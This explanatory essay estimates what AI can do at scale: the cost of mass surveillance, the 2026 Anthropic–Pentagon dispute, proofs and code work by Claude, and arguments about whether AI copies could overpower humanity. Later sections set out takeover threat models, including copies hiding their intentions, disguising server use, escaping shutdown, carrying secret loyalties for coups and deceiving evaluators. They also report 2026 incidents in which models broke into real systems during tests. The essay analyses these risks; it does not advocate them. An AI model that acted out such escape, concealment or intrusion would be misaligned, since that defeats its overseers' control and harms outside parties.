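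### Reading ten million people's messages

Suppose a government wants to read every message that ten million people send. The calculation uses round assumptions rather than measurements:

- Each person sends 50 messages a day.
- A message has 30 tokens, or about 22 words.
- The AI costs $4 per million tokens it reads.
- A human reader needs ten seconds per message and works eight hours a day without a break.

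The AI has to read

10,000,000 × 50 × 30 = 15 billion tokens a day

which costs about $60,000. People would have to spend

500,000,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 1.39 million hours a day

which takes about 174,000 readers. If each reader earned $30,000 a year, their pay would come to $5.2 billion, against $22 million for the AI, or about $2.20 for each person it monitors.

The $60,000 covers reading only the messages themselves. If the program handled each message separately and needed 270 tokens of instructions every time, the cost would be ten times higher. Many messages, such as "same place as last time", are unclear without context. Rereading each person's past 30 days of messages every day would cost $1.8 million a day. The AI might also miss some connections, since models are less accurate at some tasks when the text is long. But human readers would need the context too, and the cost of running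 a model keeps falling.

### When readers were scarce

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, came about as close to watching a whole population as an agency could with human staff. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees, one for every 180 people in the country, and well over 150,000 informants. The 174,000 readers in the example would be nearly twice its full-time staff, and they would cover only the messages of a smaller population. The Stasi left behind about 111 kilometres of files, but it still had to choose whom to watch closely.

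Human readers also limit what a government can do, because they can talk or refuse. A secret programme with 174,000 readers needs all of them to keep quiet, and some may object when they find out what their work is for. An AI system needs far fewer people. It may still refuse, but only if its developer trained it to or put restrictions around it that the government can't remove.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

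In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow Anthropic's Claude models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He pointed out that US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine records that may be harmless individually into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

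Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, according to the German broadcaster DW. But Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against such surveillance, quoted press reports that the Pentagon wanted to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, including location and browsing records. Both statements can be true if analysing purchased data doesn't count as surveillance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that official reassurances rest on this assumption.

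OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War the day after Amodei's statement. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance that explicitly covers purchased personal data. The National Security Agency and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use the models.

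Tech Policy Press still objected that the ban applies only to "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, which might not cover Americans whose data turns up in a large dataset that an agency collected for another purpose. Critics also told Fortune (2026) that a government can change what is lawful. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed. It also plans to check for misuse with classifiers, which are programs that sort users' requests. Reading at scale can therefore also help a company monitor the government, if the company is free to act on what it finds.

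The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. In August a federal judge in California called the measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

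In a parallel case in September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court pointed to the restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one.

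Even if Anthropic wins, its refusal limits a government less than the shortage of human readers did, because the government can buy from a company with looser terms or download an open model such as Kimi and run it on its own computers.

### Software work by volume

Surveillance programmes are mostly secret, so the best evidence of what AI can do at scale comes from software. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Fuzzing works at scale but involves almost no judgement. It can find crashes but can't show that none remain, because even a 100-byte file has 2^800 possible contents.

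A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program, but experts have needed years to write one for a real program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. The comparison slightly overstates Claude's achievement, because its proofs showed only that the libraries don't crash, while the seL4 proof established that the kernel does everything its specification requires.

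The proofs Claude wrote run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Someone who read one line a second for eight hours every day would need 17 years to read them all. A program called Rocq checks each step, so nobody has to. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

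The guarantees for the 123 libraries cover only 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a simplified model of the computer (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A library could pass and still give wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells this kind of verification, but their point holds because a proof checker can't check whether someone chose the right property.

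Volume made a similar difference in mathematics. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a 129-page paper in 1995, and mathematicians had been working together since 2024 to put a proof of it into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished the job in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of the theorems, which they used to choose what to prove next.

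In a third project, an Anthropic research model sped up more than 30 programs that scientists use to predict and design proteins and other large molecules. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that the work took just under four weeks and made the programs about four times as fast on average. A skilled engineer could probably have improved any one of them, but few laboratories could spare an engineer for each.

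A company that moves its software from an old programming language to a new one may have to change the code in tens of thousands of places. Ordinary software can make the changes that are the same everywhere. For the rest, someone has to work out what the old code was meant to do, so companies often put off the migration for years. Copies of an AI can work on different parts of the code at once and run the company's tests after each change.

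Human experts looking for security flaws concentrate on important programs, so a flaw in an obscure library can survive for years. Copies of an AI can examine every library, as the 45 agents that found 266 vulnerabilities did on a small scale. Attackers can do the same. A program's owner can search it before releasing it, but then has to fix the flaws and get users to install the fixes.

### False alarms

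Errors multiply with volume too. Suppose 1,000 of the ten million people in the example are planning a violent attack. The AI flags 99% of them, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- 1,000 × 99% = 990 plotters
- 9,999,000 × 1% = 99,990 innocent people

The AI is right about 99% of the population, but only about one in a hundred of the people it flags is a plotter. This is the base-rate problem, in which most alarms are false because the thing someone is looking for is very rare.

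A second check that was equally accurate and fully independent would leave 980 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people on the list, but another copy of the same model wouldn't be independent. Human investigators could check the first list instead. At ten hours a case, this would keep about 560 of them busy for a year. A large state could afford that, but it would be investigating almost 100,000 innocent people.

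The base-rate problem is much smaller when the target is common. Suppose the government wants to find its critics, who make up 10% of the population. The same AI would flag 990,000 critics and 90,000 other people, so about 92% of the people it flagged would be critics. Reading at scale is therefore better suited to repressing a large opposition than to finding a few terrorists. A repressive government may not mind the errors if it wants people to fear being flagged.

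False alarms matter less in the search for software flaws, because a program can quickly test most of them.

### Access to the data

The $60,000 a day pays only for reading messages the government already has. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, and a better AI doesn't change that. Lack of access to data also limits useful projects. A hospital may have an AI that can find a dangerous drug interaction in a million patients' records, but no permission to combine those records.

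Much other data is already easy to access. EPIC, a privacy organisation, warns that the US government wants to use purchased data to spy on Americans in bulk without warrants. The Department of Homeland Security has spent millions of dollars on AI tools that combine social media monitoring with visa records and produce automated threat assessments of foreigners, according to the policy group ARI.

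Agencies also hold messages collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them collect foreigners' communications, including messages to and from Americans, without individual warrants. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and Restore the Fourth objects that this could include Americans' messages collected this way. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) argues that applying language models to this material erodes the rules that protect Americans.

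Those rules are already under strain. The American Prospect reports that in March a judge on the surveillance court objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process messages, but still approved the programme for another year. Section 702 expired in June. *EFF to Congress* (Guariglia, 2026) describes how its supporters were pushing in November to renew it as part of a bill that Congress has to pass.

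The validity of automated steps under Section 702 is an older legal question that also becomes more important when software can understand what it reads. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that validity should depend on "human observability". An AI could read every message and show an official only a list of names, so much would then depend on what counts as observing.

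Access to data is therefore often the real limit, but AI also affects how much access agencies seek. An agency without enough people to read its data has little reason to collect everything. Once AI can do the reading at almost no cost, data that used to sit unread becomes valuable, and agencies have more reason to buy it or to ask for the legal power to collect it.

### Before anyone agrees on AGI

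People still disagreed about whether any model was AGI when Claude wrote its proofs and the Pentagon argued with Anthropic. So AI didn't have to reach human level to process data at scale, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the threshold has no special importance. An AI can sort short messages by subject with much less ability than an analyst needs.

Better judgement changes which jobs AI can do in bulk. A keyword search from the 1990s would flag a message saying that a film "bombed", while a current model can tell that the message is about a film. Each copy of an AI that fully matched a good detective could notice that someone's story doesn't fit their travel records, decide what to check next and keep investigating for months.

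Assigning a full-time AI detective to each of the ten million people would cost far more than reading their messages. At May 2026 prices, ten million copies writing all year would cost about $44 billion with Kimi K2.6 or $330 billion with GPT-5.5, plus the cost of everything the copies read. For now, a government would still have to choose whom to watch this closely, as the Stasi did, although it could watch far more people than the Stasi could.

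## Whether catastrophe requires superintelligence

Many AI researchers worry about a catastrophe in which AI kills most people or permanently takes power away from them. This would be worse than mass surveillance, which could do lasting harm but still leave people in control of the world. Researchers disagree on how capable the AI would have to be. It might have to be a superintelligence that outthinks all of humanity, or a very large number of copies of an AI no cleverer than a person might be enough.

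### One mind against everyone

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the best-known account of the danger from a single mind. *Superintelligence 8*, another set of notes from the book's reading group, lists six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that only matched the best human hacker wouldn't have the hacking superpower.

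Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts their story of an AI called Sable, which releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, because it knows that people will turn to it for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would probably find a method that nobody can foresee, and they don't predict this particular plot.

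Even Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI has to be superintelligent to cause human extinction. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of their book's online supplement, distinguishes superhuman AI, which is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, from superintelligence, with which even groups of people can't compete in any important field. Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, starts out only slightly smarter than people, and Yudkowsky and Soares call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing extinction.

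Sable doesn't have to be a single mind either. In the book, it can think across hundreds of thousands of chips at once, which would require new methods. The video channel AI in Context retold the story with many separate copies that reason in tokens, like current language models. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

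### Enough copies of an ordinary mind

In the Cold Takes post where he estimated several hundred million copies, Karnofsky goes further and argues that the copies could defeat humanity without being more capable than people. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He assumes that the copies would want to do this and leaves the reasons for later posts.

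Only some steps of his argument depend on that assumption:

| Step | Who has to share the aim of overthrowing people? |
|---|---|
| A developer trains a human-level AI and runs a huge number of copies. | Nobody, because this is profitable |
| The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, until there are billions. | Nobody |
| Businesses and armies let copies make decisions and operate robots, vehicles and weapons. | Nobody |
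| The copies mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to win. | Many copies, for a long time |
| Some copies gain control of servers that people can't switch off. | A small group |
| From this headquarters, they make money, build factories and develop weapons. | A small group |
| Copies around the world join the attack or stop working for their owners. | Most copies, including those that people rely on for defence |

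Identical weights don't guarantee a shared aim, as Anthropic found when three copies of a model took each other for saboteurs. But training could accidentally give a model an unwanted aim, which every copy would then have from the start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that nobody can give a model a particular goal by adjusting its weights by hand, or say with certainty how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful AIs to have goals and pursue them stubbornly, because stubbornness helps with many kinds of tasks.

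This makes an unwanted aim possible, but Karnofsky's last step also requires most copies in the world to share that aim, hide it successfully and recognise the same moment to act. Models from competing developers would presumably have to do the same, unless one developer had most of the market.

Karnofsky also considers what would happen if people deliberately ran very few copies. Unused computing power would then be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into some servers, copy itself and recruit a few people to rent more servers. To outsiders, the operation might look like a new trading firm. One AI with the wrong aim could be enough, since its copies could inherit its plans.

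### Copies that obey the wrong people

The copies don't need an aim of their own if a person gives them one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power, because AI workers could replace the officials and soldiers whose refusal has often stopped rulers. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, for example, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

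They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's chief executive could openly replace staff with AI that is loyal only to them. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep wherever people used it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

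Open replacement needs the least capable AI, since a copy that can do an ordinary official's job is enough. Officials are also easier to replace than soldiers, because most of their work is on computers. To replace soldiers, a ruler would need large numbers of robots or drones, or human troops who obeyed the AI's orders. Sole access, by contrast, only helps if the AI is well ahead of the versions everyone else has.

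A commenter on the post argues that an attempted coup of this kind would also make it easy for AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily have the people it was replacing watch it. If the AI did hand power to the plotters, it would have done what its users wanted, but the outcome could still be bad for everyone else.

Criminals could also use copies of an AI for crimes smaller than taking over a country. *Keep the Future Human* imagines a crime syndicate whose AI hacks, impersonates and blackmails thousands of victims at once, and adapts much faster than the police. Such a syndicate would need no employees who might inform on it, but the harm would probably fall far short of a global catastrophe.

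### Switching the copies off

A serious weakness of AI copies is that each one stops as soon as its computer loses power. They can't hide in the mountains like a rebel army, because they run in large data centres that somebody else owns and can locate. An AI that captured a data centre would still need people to supply electricity and replace broken chips. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, notes that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and that another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of AI chips.

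Aguirre proposes that each chip carry out only a limited amount of computation before it needs a new digital licence, so that a regulator could stop a model by refusing to renew it. He adds that a chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it responds to a signal, since no signal travels faster than light.

Karnofsky replies that people would have to notice the danger before they switched anything off. Copies could make a company's servers look busy with ordinary work while using them for something else. They could also use persuasion, payment or threats to get people to buy a site for them, which a person would then legally own. He thinks a fairly modest site would hold a huge population of AIs.

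The hardware figures for current models make this less likely. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can run about 870 copies of Kimi K2.6, so a million copies would need about 1,150 racks, or 83,000 chips. Someone would have to buy these and supply them with as much electricity as a large factory uses. Ten thousand copies would need only 12 racks, which would be much easier to hide. Ten thousand agents were enough to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but they are far too few to outnumber humanity.

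A hidden group would therefore have to depend on skill, allies or better technology, at least until chips became far more efficient. The larger population in Karnofsky's argument is the one that people run openly. They may be reluctant to switch it off because, once hospitals, banks and armies depend on AI, stopping it would cause a disaster of its own. Aguirre thinks AI could eventually become as hard to turn off as the oil industry or the internet.

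### Defenders with copies of their own

If a few thousand copies of a human-level AI turn against people, governments and companies could use millions of others to stop them. The defenders would have more chips, and they could work in the open. They could search their software for weaknesses before attackers did, trace suspicious payments and look for unusual electricity use. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if human-level AI exists for several years before anything far more capable, people will face superintelligence in a very different world from today's.

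Karnofsky answers that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs on every side are willing to work together against people. He is right if most copies are willing to do this, because the AIs people relied on for defence would secretly be on the other side. But his answer fails if only some copies are willing, which seems at least as likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about defence. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, also from the book's supplement, points out that foreign spies can still listen to American officials' calls through weaknesses in the phone network. Even if American laboratories refused to make DNA for a dangerous virus, a laboratory abroad might do it for enough money. An AI that could secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would probably be dangerous itself.

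Much of this argument requires a superintelligent attacker. A laboratory that checks orders against a list of known viruses might well stop a human-level AI, but not an AI that could design a new virus to get past the check. Ordinary defences therefore work much better against copies of a human-level AI than against superintelligence. They still have gaps, and attackers may need to get through only once. A single released virus could spread around the world even if the defenders had stopped a hundred others.

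### Slow factories and strong institutions

Copies can plan quickly, but construction would still be slow. A weapons factory may take as long to build as a data centre, about two years. People would have time to notice unusual building work, and an AI without robots would need human workers for almost every step.

Karnofsky replies that people would do much of the building anyway. If companies sell millions of robots that AI can operate, an attacker could take control of those instead of building a secret factory. People could also help without knowing it, as they already do when they manufacture a part from an emailed design. And a delay matters less if nobody suspects the AI copies. But each additional helper, payment or delivery increases the chance that somebody will ask questions.

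Some attacks need little new equipment. An AI copy could attack a power grid or a bank entirely through computers. A grid attack might kill many people if hospitals lost power for long enough, but society has recovered from large disasters. Permanent control of the world would also require something that prevents people from rebuilding.

Human institutions are also used to dealing with powerful groups. The American and Chinese governments each command millions of skilled people and a large nuclear arsenal, but neither has conquered the world. Rivals, laws and their own citizens restrain them. Even Aguirre grants that human-level or expert-level AI might be manageable, partly because the world already contains many clever people and more or less manages them.

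But those restraints depend on how people behave and what limits them. A conspirator may confess, go to prison or grow old, and an army can't double in size over a weekend. An AI that the police have shut down can restart from a saved copy, and an owner with enough chips can add a million more copies. The restraints weaken further as AI copies take over the jobs of the people who now enforce them, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also fear.

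Speed could make an institution hard to govern even if its workers were no cleverer than the person in charge. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times as fast as she does. If she left for a day, she would return to more than three months of decisions. She could ask for summaries, but they would come from the people she was trying to supervise.

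People might also give up control without resisting. In another of Aguirre's examples, a military commander faces an enemy whose AI makes decisions faster than any person could. The commander has to rely on AI too, and since its advice is usually good, he eventually approves whatever it recommends. A company under pressure from its competitors may do the same. The process is gradual, so people could in principle stop at any point, but whoever stopped first would be at a disadvantage.

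### One flaw in every copy

Suppose a general orders 100 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and he needs all of them to obey. If each has a 10% chance of refusing and decides independently, the chance that nobody refuses is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.0027%

or about one in 38,000. If he gives the order to 100 copies of an AI that always make the same decision, the chance is 90%. Real soldiers influence each other and real copies don't always agree, so the true difference is smaller. But replacing people with copies removes many separate chances for someone to refuse.

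The same calculation can favour the public. With 100 people, the general can keep asking until he finds a few who will fire, but if the developer has trained the model to refuse such orders reliably, he can't find a more obedient copy.

Identical copies also share weaknesses. Scher and colleagues report that it is relatively easy to write a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it not to do. A jailbreak that works on one copy will usually work on the others in similar circumstances, whereas a spy who bribes one official still has to bribe the others. Someone who secretly tampers with a model's training affects every copy.

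Repairs can spread just as widely. A developer that runs all the copies on its own servers can fix them all by replacing the model once, while retraining every soldier in an army would take years. Testing is also more useful, because an investigator who finds a secret loyalty in one copy has found it in all of them. She could test one copy with thousands of different illegal orders before the model is deployed. She might still miss the problem, because AI systems have sometimes deceived their evaluators, as Aguirre notes.

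But a repair doesn't undo earlier harm, and it may not reach every copy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the computers couldn't start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Similarly, an AI developer can't repair a stolen copy of a model, or force people who downloaded an open model to install a new version.

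### The break-ins of 2026

Karnofsky predicted in 2022 that there would be "scattered incidents" in which AI systems tried to cause trouble, and that people would go on using AI anyway. He thought some systems might exploit security holes because of bugs or other unusual conditions. This is roughly what happened in 2026. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and Claude models broke into real outside systems in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September.

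Anthropic had been testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that models from Meta and Google had also entered companies' systems during tests.

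So AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to harm outsiders without being asked. But the incidents don't support the more speculative part of Karnofsky's argument. The models were trying to complete the tests Anthropic had set them, and the company found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Breaking into a server is also much easier than keeping control of it after the owner finds out.

The failure of Anthropic's barrier is slightly more worrying for anyone who relies on containment, because an ordinary human mistake caused it, and people will make more of those as they run more AI copies. Karnofsky also doubts that early incidents would give enough warning, because people in civil wars and revolutions can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

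### Where to draw the line

In October 2025, scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the political strategist Steve Bannon as a supporter. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for the ban to last until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

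A ban that starts at superintelligence is sufficient only if people can survive everything that human-level AI does, including what its users make it do. There must also be enough time between human-level AI and superintelligence for a government to notice that a company is getting close and stop it.

Such a ban also has to specify whether many copies count together. The Statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but it doesn't say whether a single copy must be able to do this. If Genewein and colleagues are right that millions of fast human-level systems would amount to superintelligence, a company that already had such a system could reach superintelligence just by buying more chips to run more copies.

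Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would stop earlier, before full AGI, though he still sets that threshold high, at the level of top experts. He would allow weaker general-purpose AI under regulation, but he argues that "we won't get to stay at roughly human level", because competition and self-improvement would push AI further. His line makes sense only if full AGI would either lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to intervene or be catastrophically dangerous itself.

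He believes both. One of his reasons is the risk of war. A government may attack a rival's data centres if it thinks the rival's AI project will soon give that rival a permanent military advantage. A mistaken belief could start that war just as easily as a correct one, so the AI might not have to work as well as people expect. His proposal also assumes that people can get most of AI's benefits from systems that lack at least one of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

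Scher and colleagues would stop AI development at a similar point, but for a narrower reason. They think humanity could probably survive most other AI disasters, such as large cyberattacks or new biological weapons, but not a superintelligence that turned against it. They would still stop before AGI that could automate AI research, because they think such AI might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. If it sped up research only a little, the case for stopping there would be much weaker.

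Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about one five-hundredth of what Grok 4 used. It would also ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored sites. The training limit would have to fall over time as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. At that rate, a developer could do the same work after five years with about a hundredth of the computation. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms.

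A limit on training does not limit how many copies of an existing model can run. Scher and colleagues would allow people to keep using current AI, which is reasonable if the danger comes from more capable models. Anyone persuaded by Karnofsky would also want to limit the number of copies, or at least what they control. Aguirre's proposed cap on how much inference a connected AI system can perform comes closer to this, but separate systems could each stay under the cap and still exchange messages over the internet.

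None of these limits would stop a ruler from staffing a government with obedient copies of a model that was already legal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend different protections, such as training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for secret loyalties and making sure no small group has sole access to the most powerful systems. These would still be useful if OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence, as Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*.
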